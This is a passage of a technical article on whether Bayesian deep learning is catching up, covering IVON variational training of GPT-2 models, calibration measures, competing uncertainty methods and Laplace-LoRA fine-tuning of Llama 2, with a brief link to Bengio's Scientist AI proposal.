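# Variational learning and Laplace fine-tuning of large language models as evidence that Bayesian deep learning is catching up

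## Bayesian and standard training of neural networks

Bayesian deep learning is a branch of machine learning that gives a neural network a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Standard training produces a single value for each weight. Researchers proposed the main Bayesian methods in the early 1990s, hoping for networks whose confidence would match their reliability. For three decades, those methods were less accurate than standard training, needed more computation and could handle only smaller networks. From 2023 on, several groups reported results that suggested that this gap was closing, some of them on language models with billions of weights. The results also matter outside the field because Scientist AI, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a safer kind of AI system, relies on Bayesian prediction.

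### One setting of the weights, or many

Standard training starts from random weights. The network makes predictions on a batch of training examples, a loss function measures how wrong they are, and an optimizer moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training stops after many thousands of steps, and the final weights are what statisticians call a point estimate. Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight and also shrinks all weights slightly toward zero at each step.

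A point estimate keeps only one setting of a network's weights, even when others fit the training data equally well. Suppose a tiny network judges whether a mushroom is poisonous from its cap (1 for red, −1 for brown) and its smell (1 for bitter, −1 for mild). It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to get a logit, and converts the logit into a probability that the mushroom is poisonous. A logit of 4 gives 98%, 0 gives 50%, and −4 gives 2%. In the training data, every red mushroom smelled bitter and was poisonous, and every brown one smelled mild and was harmless. For simplicity, the weights have only two possible settings. Setting A has a weight of 4 on the cap and 0 on the smell, and setting B has the reverse. Both give the right answer a probability of 98% on every training example, so they have the same loss.

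Suppose somebody picks a red mushroom with a mild smell. The network gives a 98% chance that it is poisonous under setting A and 2% under setting B. Standard training ends in one setting or the other, depending on its random start, and the prediction is near-certain either way.

The Bayesian calculation begins with a prior, which is the probability given to each setting before seeing any data, here 50% for A and 50% for B. Each prior probability is multiplied by how well the setting predicted the data, and the results are rescaled to add up to one, giving the posterior. Since A and B predicted the data equally well, each still has a probability of 50%. The average of their two predictions is also 50%, which is all that these data justify. If the mushroom then turns out to be poisonous, repeating the calculation raises the posterior probability of A to 98%.

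In a real network, each hypothesis is one possible setting of millions or billions of weights, and the distribution over these settings is the weight posterior. Posterior averaging makes a prediction by drawing several settings at random from this distribution, running the network once with each, and averaging the probabilities, so ten draws require ten runs for every answer. Computing the weight posterior exactly is infeasible for a network of any useful size, so practical methods approximate it.

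### Two approximations and an adapter

Variational learning picks a simple family of distributions in advance and trains the member that comes closest to the posterior. The usual choice is an independent Gaussian for each weight, with a mean and a standard deviation. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, write the quantity to minimize as

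L(q) = λ · E_q[ℓ(θ)] + KL(q ‖ p)

Here θ stands for the weights, q for the distribution being trained, p for the prior, and ℓ for the average loss per training example. The first term is the expected loss for weights drawn from q, multiplied by a factor λ that usually equals the number of training examples. Minimizing this term alone would concentrate q on the single best setting of the weights, which is again a point estimate. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. If it were the only term, q would stay equal to the prior and nothing would be learned. With both terms, the Gaussian becomes narrow for weights where a small change would harm the predictions and stays wide for weights that hardly matter. More data means a larger λ, and so a narrower q.

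The Laplace approximation is applied after a network has been trained in the ordinary way. It measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the final weights and places a Gaussian there that is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. Much of its appeal is that it requires no change to training. Its weakness is that the Gaussian describes only the neighbourhood of the one solution that training reached.

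Size is a problem for Laplace as well. A full description of the curvature has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 7 billion weights would need a table of 7 billion by 7 billion. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) avoids much of this problem by using LoRA adapters, a standard way to fine-tune a model (train it further on a specific task) with few trainable weights. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while its rank-8 adapter has 65,536. The team counted roughly 6 million trainable numbers across all of Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta.

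Yang and colleagues also give a reason to expect Bayesian methods to help more in fine-tuning than in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Pretrained models already have fairly trustworthy probabilities, but fine-tuned ones tend to be overconfident. Fine-tuning also uses far less data, so many settings of the weights fit it equally well.

### Measuring confidence

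"Trustworthy" has a definition here. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence equals its rate of success: of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the predictions. Take ten invented answers to yes-or-no questions:

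| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 8.3 points | 2.5 |
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 5 points | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to 11 points, so the ECE is 11%, or 0.11 in the notation of most papers.

A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish reliable answers from unreliable ones. Seven of the ten answers above were right, so a model that gave the same answers with 70% confidence in each would have an ECE of zero. Papers therefore also report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. In expectation, NLL is lowest only when the model's probabilities are the true ones. The ten answers have an NLL of 0.66, and almost half of it comes from the single mistake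 made at 95% confidence. Because of that mistake, their NLL is slightly worse than the 0.61 that 70% confidence in every answer would give.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The usual metric is perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

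### Cheaper routes to the same goal

Some alternatives to Bayesian methods need little computation or no new mathematics. The one that needs the least computation is temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's logits by one number, chosen to minimize the NLL on labelled data held back from training. Guo and colleagues found that as image classifiers had become more accurate, they had also become more overconfident. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.53%. Temperature scaling reduced this to 1.26%, and finding the number took a fraction of a second.

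The correction does not change accuracy, because dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other correction linear in the logits has this property. They also note that language models are reasonably well calibrated after pretraining, but that both reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering) damage calibration.

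Temperature scaling divides the logits by the same number for every input, so it cannot single out an input for which the training data provide little evidence. In the mushroom example, dividing every logit by 4 lowers the network's confidence from 98% to 73% on the odd red mushroom with the mild smell, and by exactly as much on the ordinary ones. If Bayesian training is worth the extra computation, it is most likely to be so for inputs like the odd mushroom.

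Deep ensembles can single it out. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained several networks, five by default, from different random starts and averaged their probabilities. Some runs would reach setting A and others B, and the average would reveal the disagreement. They offered the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks and found its uncertainty estimates as good or better. The method multiplies the compute needed for training by the number of networks.

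Monte Carlo dropout falls somewhere between Bayesian and standard training. Dropout switches off random units of the network at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that this training can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching on at prediction time and averages several runs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted the Bayesian interpretation, pointing out that a posterior has to depend on the data, whereas the experimenter often just picks the dropout rate.

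### Why Bayesian training seemed to fail at scale

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) that there was still no publicized use of Bayesian neural networks in industry in early 2020. Part of the reason was that using a Gaussian for each weight doubles the number of trainable quantities, since each Gaussian needs a mean and a standard deviation. Drawing random weights at every step also adds noise to the gradients, which the optimizer uses to update the weights. In *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015), Diederik Kingma and colleagues identified this noise as what limited variational methods, and acknowledged that Bayesian methods for weights had not yet outperformed plain dropout.

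Wenzel and colleagues sampled the weight posteriors of two modest networks, an image classifier and a classifier of film reviews, using a slow method whose accuracy they checked separately. Averaged predictions from the posterior were worse than those of one ordinary network. They improved only when the researchers made the posterior "cold" by raising it to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. At T = 1/10, this amounts to counting every training example ten times and sharpening the prior to match. (Temperature scaling is different because it changes the output probabilities and leaves the weights alone.) The image classifier did best with T below 1/10, and it still beat the ordinary network at T = 1/10,000. If the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes predicts badly, approximating it more accurately does not help. The team also found that variational papers had already been cooling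 their posteriors by shrinking the KL term to a half, a tenth or as little as a hundred-thousandth of its proper weight.

Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov disputed the diagnosis in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), calling the benefit of cold posteriors "neither surprising nor discouraging". Izmailov and colleagues then reported in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) that cold posteriors were unnecessary for near-optimal performance, and that the effect was largely an artifact of data augmentation, which means training on cropped and flipped copies of each image.

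The need for cold temperatures persists without data augmentation, its best-known explanation. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) left augmentation out and lowered the temperature step by step on three small image datasets. Variational methods with independent Gaussians still depended heavily on cooling. These included IVON, an optimizer that works much like Adam and provides a good part of the evidence for a Bayesian revival. Even at their best temperatures, these methods had the weakest results, while methods that train several networks and push them apart did best. The tuning was limited (IVON got twelve combinations of settings for each case), and small image classifiers are very different from language models.

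The theoretical doubts concern the independent Gaussians themselves. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) trained a network with 50 hidden units to predict house prices and found that 39 of them had become inactive because of the KL term. Once a unit's outgoing weight is tightly concentrated at zero, its 13 incoming weights no longer affect any prediction, so they can return to the prior, where they add nothing to the KL term. This improves the objective even though the network fits the data worse. In *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021), Coker and colleagues proved that a related pull toward zero acts on all the output weights as the number of hidden units tends to infinity. This is a concern because very large networks perform best.

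In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied the gap between two clusters of data, where a model's uncertainty should increase. For a network with one hidden layer and independent Gaussians, they proved that on certain lines through the input space, the variance at a point between two others cannot exceed the sum of the variances at those two. If the variance is low at both clusters, it must therefore also be low between them, whatever the optimizer or prior. Monte Carlo dropout has a similar limitation.

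The same authors proved that the restriction disappears in principle with two or more hidden layers, but in their experiments variational training often failed to find the better solutions. A later thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), includes a three-layer network that does become less certain in the gap, though less so than a slow reference method. The proof therefore establishes the limitation only for shallow networks, which are not used for language, and experiments are needed to show whether deep networks share it in practice.

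In the best experiment of the period, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) trained an 18-layer image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Their paper, *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, reports that the variational optimizer VOGN reached 67.4% accuracy, against 66.4% for Adam (the parent of AdamW) and 67.8% for plain gradient descent. VOGN's ECE was 0.029, less than half that of either. Monte Carlo dropout had a lower ECE, 0.012, after heavy tuning of the dropout rate. Each pass through the data took VOGN 76 seconds, against 44 for Adam, because VOGN squares the gradient of every training example separately. On other networks it ran two to five times slower than Adam. VOGN also counted each ImageNet image five times to allow for augmentation, a practice that Wenzel and colleagues list among the cases of cooling.

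### Scientist AI and four questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own, as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by estimating how probable a statement is given those theories. Both would explicitly track uncertainty. The proposed uses are speeding up scientific research, checking AI agents' actions before they take effect, and helping people build more capable systems safely. Scientist AI is Bayesian in that it uses a posterior over explanations, whose hypotheses are statements or causal models about the world, whereas the hypotheses in a weight posterior are settings of a network's weights. Progress on one kind of posterior does not necessarily advance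 the other. To help, Scientist AI would have to be ready before agents become dangerous.

Four questions decide how much any of the results since 2023 can count for.

1. Does the method match standard training at equal cost? The comparison has to be with a well-tuned optimizer such as AdamW, and the bill has to include the extra runs that posterior averaging needs for every answer.
2. Does its uncertainty beat cheap non-Bayesian corrections? An improvement over an uncorrected network proves little when temperature scaling is nearly free.
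3. Does the result hold at the size of current leading models? Bayesian methods have worked on small networks before and then stalled on larger ones.
4. Is it the kind of inference that Scientist AI needs? A method could pass the other three tests and still say nothing about which explanation of the data is true.

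## Training GPT-2-size models from scratch with a variational optimizer

VOGN, a variational optimizer from 2019, was slow because it needed the squared gradient of every training example to decide how wide each weight's Gaussian should be. IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) gets the widths from the one gradient per batch that standard training already computes. Shen and colleagues used it to train three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model. All three ended with slightly lower perplexity than the same models trained with AdamW.

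### One step of IVON

For each weight, IVON keeps a mean m and a number h that estimates the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as that weight moves. The standard deviation σ follows from h. One training step looks like this, with AdamW alongside:

| | IVON | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | draw θ from a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ | use the current θ |
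| Gradient | ĝ = gradient of the loss at θ | the same |
| Scale | ĥ = ĝ · (θ − m)/σ² | ĝ² |
| Momentum | g ← β1·g + (1 − β1)·ĝ | the same |
| Running scale | h ← β2·h + (1 − β2)·ĥ + ½(1 − β2)²·(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ) | v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·ĝ² |
| Step | m ← m − α·(g + δm)/(h + δ) | θ ← θ − α·(g/√v + wθ) |
| Width | σ ← 1/√(λ(h + δ)) | none |

Here α is the step size, and β1 and β2 control how slowly the running averages change. The constants δ and w set the strength of weight decay, the slight shrinking of all weights toward zero. The factor λ is the one in the variational objective. (Both optimizers also correct g for having started at zero. AdamW does the same for v and adds a tiny constant to √v.)

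For example, a single weight with m = 0.5, h = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and λ = 10,000 has σ = 1/√(10,000 × (0.99 + 0.01)) = 0.01. If the random draw lands one standard deviation above the mean, at θ = 0.51, and the gradient there is 0.02, the curvature estimate ĥ is 0.02 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 2, about twice the running value h. With β2 = 0.9, the three terms of the update are 0.891, 0.2 and 0.005, so h rises to about 1.096. With β1 = 0 (no momentum) and a step size of 0.1, the mean moves by 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.005)/1.106, from 0.5 to about 0.4977. The Gaussian narrows slightly, to a σ of about 0.0095, because the new curvature estimate was higher than the running value.

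A parabolic loss shows why multiplying the gradient by the displacement measures curvature. If the loss has curvature c and its minimum at θ*, the gradient at the sampled point θ is c(θ − θ*), which equals c(m − θ*) + c(θ − m). When this sum is multiplied by (θ − m)/σ² and averaged over many draws, the first term becomes zero because the draws are symmetric about m, and the second becomes c because the average of (θ − m)² is σ². For any other smooth loss, the same calculation gives the average curvature under the Gaussian.

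An estimate from a single draw is unreliable, though. If the same gradient of 0.02 had come from a draw at 0.49, the estimate would have been −2. IVON therefore averages over many steps and includes a third term in the update of h. If the gradient at 0.51 had been −0.2, ĥ would have been −20. Without the third term, h would then drop to about −1.1, the next step would go uphill, and σ would be the square root of a negative number. With the term, h would be about 1.09. In general, writing s for h + δ and d for (1 − β2)(ĥ − h), the new value of s is [s² + (s + d)²]/(2s), which is always positive and at least half the old value.

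The step resembles Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature. On a parabola, a Newton step with a step size of 1 lands exactly on the minimum. AdamW instead divides the gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, so when successive gradients are similar, it moves each weight by about the step size α, however large the gradients are.

The random draw also affects which solution training finds. When σ is small, averaging the loss over the draws adds roughly ½σ²c per weight to the loss at the mean, ℓ(m), where c is the curvature for that weight. If two solutions have the same loss at the mean, the flatter one therefore has the lower average loss. This effect on m remains even if one discards σ after training and uses only the mean.

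Storing Gaussians takes almost no extra memory, although an old objection to them is that they double the number of trainable quantities. AdamW keeps three numbers per weight (θ, g and v), and IVON also keeps three (m, g and h). Drawing random weights does take time.

### GPT-2 with IVON and with AdamW

The three models had 125, 355 and 773 million weights. Shen and colleagues trained each on 49.2 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and measured perplexity on held-out text. The last column converts the difference to nats per token, the unit of NLL.

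| Weights | AdamW perplexity | IVON perplexity | Difference in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 |

A difference of 0.031 nats means that the IVON model gave the correct token about 3% more probability on average. For comparison, AdamW's loss fell by 0.11 nats when the model grew from 355 to 773 million weights, so switching to IVON reduced the loss by a little over a quarter as much as more than doubling the model did. The advantage was larger for the two bigger models, which is encouraging for a method whose predecessors failed at scale, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Because of rounding, the true difference for the smallest model could be anything from about 0.006 to 0.017 nats.

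These perplexities were measured with the mean weights alone, so IVON's lead over AdamW comes from training rather than from posterior averaging. During training, IVON samples weights at random and uses a different update step from AdamW's. Posterior averaging lowered perplexity further, but only with more than eight samples.

Part of the same team later repeated the smallest comparison in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2025). After 100,000 training steps, the 125-million-weight model reached a perplexity of 18.0 with IVON and 18.4 with AdamW, so IVON again did better, by about 0.02 nats. However, AdamW's perplexity differed by 0.3 between the two papers, more than the original gap of 0.2 between the optimizers. Shen and colleagues report one perplexity per model and optimizer, without a spread across random seeds, so this difference is the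 best available hint of how much such runs vary. Nobody outside the team appears to have published a repeat of the GPT-2 runs.

The rerun also included a version of IVON that used more compute. From halfway through training, it computed the gradient and curvature on a batch ten times larger every ten steps, and used them to correct the noise in the steps between. Perplexity fell to 17.4. However, Daheim and colleagues got similar results with the same amount of compute by tripling the batch size in plain IVON, so the correction did not speed up training.

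IVON used a step size of 0.3 and AdamW used 0.0006, but these are hard to compare because the two optimizers divide the gradient by different quantities. The IVON run also clipped each weight's update to at most 0.001 before multiplying by the step size, so no weight could move by more than 0.0003 in one step, half of AdamW's step size. When the clip applies, a weight moves by the same amount regardless of curvature, so IVON, a Newton-like method, retains little of Newton's method for that weight.

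The final widths σ were not learned purely from data, because they also depend on the starting value of h, which the researchers picked by hand. With β2 set to 0.99999, the optimizer averaged h over roughly the last 100,000 steps, the length of the whole run, so about 37% of the starting value was still in the average when training ended. How much this matters depends on how large the measured curvatures were.

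The GPT-2 result does not seem to depend on a cold posterior, meaning here a λ well above the number of training examples. In the rerun, λ was 10 billion, below the roughly 50 billion tokens the model processed. With this λ and a starting h of 0.001, the initial σ is about 0.0003. Such a narrow Gaussian helps explain why a handful of posterior samples gave no improvement.

### Hours and settings

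team-approx-bayes' *Effective Variational Learning with IVON on GPT-2*, a blog post in which the developers present the work, concludes that there is "overwhelming evidence" for IVON as a good optimizer, "at least as good as any other optimizer that exists". The paper itself argues for something more modest, that variational learning can be effective in large networks. The GPT-2 runs are good evidence for that. For the stronger claim they are much weaker evidence, because AdamW is the only rival in them and because it may not have had an equal chance.

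One reason is that training takes longer with IVON. According to the paper's appendix, one of the GPT-2 runs took 15.0 hours with AdamW and 18.5 with IVON, and another took 37.5 and 44.7. IVON needed 23% and 19% more time for the same number of steps, although the abstract describes the computation required as nearly identical. If the comparison had used equal hours instead of equal steps, AdamW could have trained for about a fifth longer, and its perplexity would probably have fallen a little further. The developers reply that sampling is worth the extra time because it gives much better estimates of each weight's uncertainty. That may be so, but the perplexities in the table are calculated without those estimates.

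The overhead is smaller in other studies. In *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025), which trained models to answer questions about pictures, IVON took 0.8% longer than AdamW on the smallest model and 4.2% longer on the largest. Part of the extra time on the largest model came from smaller batches, which were needed because IVON used moderately more memory. In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (2024), where the same team fine-tuned a language model, drawing the weights and updating them took less than 1% of each training step. Drawing the random weights takes the same time however much data each step processes, so its share of the training time varies between set-ups.

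Tuning is the more serious problem. Shen and colleagues took AdamW's settings from earlier work but searched for IVON's on a smaller model. New optimizers often have this kind of advantage. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) points out that researchers know their own optimizer better than the ones they compare it with, and may tune it more successfully. For example, Lion's developers found that it beat AdamW, but Sophia's developers later found that AdamW was slightly better than Lion and that Sophia was better than both. IVON's lead is only 0.01 to 0.03 nats, so slightly better tuning of AdamW could close the gap, and *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that the commonly used AdamW baseline is under-tuned.

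team-approx-bayes reply that some language researchers consider a drop of 0.2 to 0.4 in perplexity significant. Such a drop would certainly be welcome if it had no drawbacks. I read the numbers differently from the team and think the runs support a narrower claim, that AdamW with ordinary settings and IVON with some search over its settings are about equally good per step.

IVON's developers write that they now rarely have difficulty tuning it. In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, however, they concede that IVON has two settings that AdamW lacks, λ and the starting width, and that results depend on choosing them well. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) also warns that a small λ can make training unstable.

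Other reports on IVON are less favourable. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), which trained networks to predict the forces between atoms, reports that IVON was highly sensitive to its settings and often diverged when training was too aggressive. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) compared IVON with a rival method on a network with 83 weights, and searched 160 combinations of settings to find good ones for IVON. With the best combination, IVON beat the rival on training NLL, −0.31 against −0.16 (values below zero are possible when the outcome is a continuous quantity). But the rival needed no search and converged in 17 passes through the data, while IVON took 500.

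Daheim and colleagues also saw some instability when they continued training a finished GPT-2 on a billion tokens of new text. IVON became less stable at larger step sizes, so they cut its step size from 0.3 to 0.04. They also cut AdamW's, from 0.0006 to 0.0001, after its loss jumped early in training. A practitioner can replace AdamW with IVON by changing a few lines of code, but should expect to spend time tuning the settings.

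### Image classifiers, a competition and fine-tuning

On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues trained a 50-layer classifier to an accuracy of 77.5% with IVON, against 76.6% with plain gradient descent and 75.2% with AdamW. IVON's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely. These results improved on VOGN, which had been slightly behind plain gradient descent on the same dataset.

The lead disappeared in the rerun by Daheim and colleagues, where all three optimizers performed about equally well. The rerun used the same settings for all three but made only 90 passes through the data, and the length of training may explain the difference. The 77.5% came from a longer run, and according to the developers, AdamW starts to overfit in long runs of image classification while IVON does not. If training length is the explanation, IVON's advantage on images comes mostly from resisting overfitting. That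 is useful when data are scarce, but less useful in language pretraining, where models usually see each text only a few times.

An earlier version of the method won a competition on approximate inference at NeurIPS 2021. The organizers scored entries by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference method that samples the posterior but needs a great deal of compute. Most of the other tests reward good predictions, whether or not they resemble what the exact posterior would give. The competition used networks small enough for the reference method to be feasible, so the result is weak evidence about models the size of GPT-2.

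Emtiyaz Khan's group began this line of work in 2014, noted the similarity to Adam in 2018, and removed the need for compute-intensive curvature calculations in 2020. After the competition, the team spent more than two years making the optimizer reliable. Many of the improvements were practical: never starting h at zero, clipping the updates, and copying Adam's step-size schedule. Variational training may have lagged for so long partly because few people had done that kind of engineering on it.

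Shen and colleagues also report better results with IVON than with AdamW when fine-tuning language models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. IVON can also be used to merge models. A common way to merge two fine-tuned copies of a model is to add both sets of weight changes to the original. IVON's curvature estimates allow each change to be weighted by its share of the total curvature. If one copy raised a weight by 0.2 with curvature h = 3 and the other lowered it by 0.1 with h = 1, the merged change is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.125, whereas simple addition gives 0.1. The copy whose loss is more sensitive to the weight has more influence. Other methods can compute such curvatures after training, and IVON only matched them in the developers' test, but it provides the curvatures without extra computation.

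### What the Gaussian adds to the predictions

If the mean weights already match AdamW, the case for calling IVON a Bayesian success depends on σ. The developers tested σ by training a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and showing it pictures of flowers, which belong to none of those classes. A good model should be less certain about the flowers. IVON separated the two kinds of picture more clearly than plain gradient descent. Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through near its end, came in between. The developers say the results are not conclusive enough to reject either of these two methods.

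*Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) has a similar test with numbers. The classifiers learned to recognize pictures of clothing and then had to tell these apart from handwritten characters. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Score |
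|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.647 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.674 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.680 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 0.796 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.813 |
| IVON, posterior averaging | 0.820 |

Most of IVON's improvement over AdamW came before any averaging, which added only 0.024. Monte Carlo dropout did about as well as the full method, given that IVON's score varied by 0.023. On another pair of datasets, plain gradient descent did about as well as IVON. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar pictures, gradient descent mistook 23.1% of the unfamiliar ones for familiar, compared with 22.3% for IVON.

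Posterior averaging helped even less in transformers that make predictions from tabular data. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) trained models of several sizes with IVON and tested them on 170 classification datasets. The smallest model had an NLL of 0.446 with the mean weights, 0.456 with a single posterior sample, and 0.449 with an average of 64 samples. A somewhat larger model was also slightly but significantly worse with eight samples than with the mean. This fits the GPT-2 result, where averaging needed more than eight samples to help.

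Averaging lowered the NLL in *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024), but so did the much simpler method of building an ensemble from one trained network by randomly rounding its weights to a coarser number format. The rounding uses no information about the posterior, yet the ensemble was competitive with IVON and did better when both started from the same trained weights. At least in that experiment, IVON's estimated posterior widths were no more useful than random rounding errors.

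Deep ensembles are a stronger baseline, since their members come from separate training runs. Shen and colleagues included them in their CIFAR-10 comparison, and Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues later ran a larger, independent test in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025). They trained each network 30 times on images, film reviews and molecules, and asked whether an ensemble improves if every member gets its own Gaussian. The Gaussians usually helped single networks. In ensembles of ten or twenty they mostly hurt, and the plain ensembles gave better probabilities on data like the training data. Ensembles with Gaussians did better on unfamiliar data, but often did worse on familiar data. The main analysis covers methods that add a Gaussian after training, but Jordahn and colleagues report the same pattern for IVON.

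One likely reason is that IVON's posterior is an independent Gaussian for each weight around a single solution. In the mushroom example, cap and smell always agree in the training data, so only the sum of the two weights affects the loss. If the weights can take any value instead of just two settings, every pair that adds up to 4 fits equally well, and the exact posterior stretches far along the line of these pairs. Independent Gaussians cannot represent this correlation between the weights. Changing either weight alone alters the prediction for every training mushroom, so IVON measures high curvature for both and makes both Gaussians narrow. For the red mushroom with the mild smell, the logit is the difference between the weights. The data leave that difference almost entirely open, but IVON's posterior gives it little uncertainty.

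Shen and colleagues answer that the method extends easily to more flexible posteriors. This is mathematically possible, but a Gaussian that tracks how every pair of weights varies together needs a table with one entry per pair, about 600 quadrillion for the largest of the three GPT-2 models. Any richer version has to fall somewhere between that full Gaussian and one that treats the weights as independent.

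The paper also acknowledges a limitation with batch normalization, a common component of image classifiers. It rescales a layer's outputs using averages collected during training, and those averages may not suit newly sampled weights. Jordahn and colleagues used a different kind of normalization for the same reason. GPT-2 is unaffected because its layers compute the rescaling separately for each input.

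## Adding uncertainty after fine-tuning with the Laplace approximation

A team has to choose IVON before training starts, but it can apply the Laplace approximation to a finished model. Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues published at ICLR in 2024, fits a Gaussian around a fine-tuned LoRA adapter. On one set of questions, it reduced the ECE of Llama 2 7B from 31% to 2% with almost no change in accuracy. But temperature scaling, a much simpler method, achieved most of the same improvement when the researchers held back some data for it.

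### A Gaussian around the trained adapter

Ordinary fine-tuning comes first and produces the trained adapter weights θ̂. Laplace-LoRA then treats the logarithm of the posterior as a parabola around θ̂, which makes the posterior a Gaussian centred there, with covariance

Σ = (F + τI)⁻¹

Here F is the curvature from the training data, I is the identity matrix, and τ is the precision (one over the variance) of a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Where F is close to zero, only the prior limits the spread.

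The method uses the Fisher information for F. For each training question, it takes the gradient of the log-probability of each possible answer, multiplies its entries in pairs, and averages the products over the answers, weighting each answer by the probability the model gives it. This requires only first derivatives and never gives a negative curvature. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) call the Fisher information the default choice for Laplace approximations of deep networks.

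The mushroom network shows why the pairs matter. Suppose its weights can take any value, and training on 1,000 mushrooms ended at setting A, with a weight of 4 on the cap and 0 on the smell. At 98% confidence, each mushroom adds about 0.018 to every entry of F, so all four entries are 17.7. With τ = 1, the logit of an ordinary red mushroom has a variance of 0.055. The logit of the odd one with the mild smell has a variance of 2, which is 36 times as high. With only the diagonal of F, both variances are 0.11, so the approximation misses the extra uncertainty about the odd mushroom, as IVON's independent Gaussians do.

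Even for an adapter, F is too large to store. The first of the two matrices in a rank-8 adapter has 4,096 inputs and 8 outputs, or 32,768 weights, so its part of F would have over a billion entries, one for each pair of weights. Laplace-LoRA uses a common shortcut, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC). In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is the product of one input and one gradient at the layer's output. KFAC therefore stores one table for pairs of inputs and another for pairs of output gradients, and multiplies entries from the two to approximate the curvature. It treats different layers as independent.

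For this matrix, the two tables are 4,096 by 4,096 and 8 by 8. The larger one has as many entries as the frozen matrix that the adapter modifies, so storing it would cancel LoRA's memory savings. Yang and colleagues therefore keep only its ten strongest directions, or 40,960 numbers. They never build the full table. Instead, they add each new input vector to the ten they have and use a singular value decomposition to find the ten directions that best summarize all eleven vectors.

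### Choosing the prior

The prior's precision τ has a large effect on the result. In the mushroom example, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance for the odd mushroom from 2 to 20 but hardly changes the variance for the ordinary one.

Yang and colleagues first choose τ by maximizing the evidence, which is the probability of the training answers averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. The Laplace approximation gives a formula for it:

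log evidence ≈ log P(data | θ̂) + log P(θ̂) + ½ log |Σ| + constant

A low τ makes the Gaussian wider, which raises the third term, but it also spreads the prior more thinly, which tends to lower the second. The best τ balances these effects, and a hundred gradient steps are enough to find it. This requires no held-out data, which is an advantage over temperature scaling when labelled examples are scarce.

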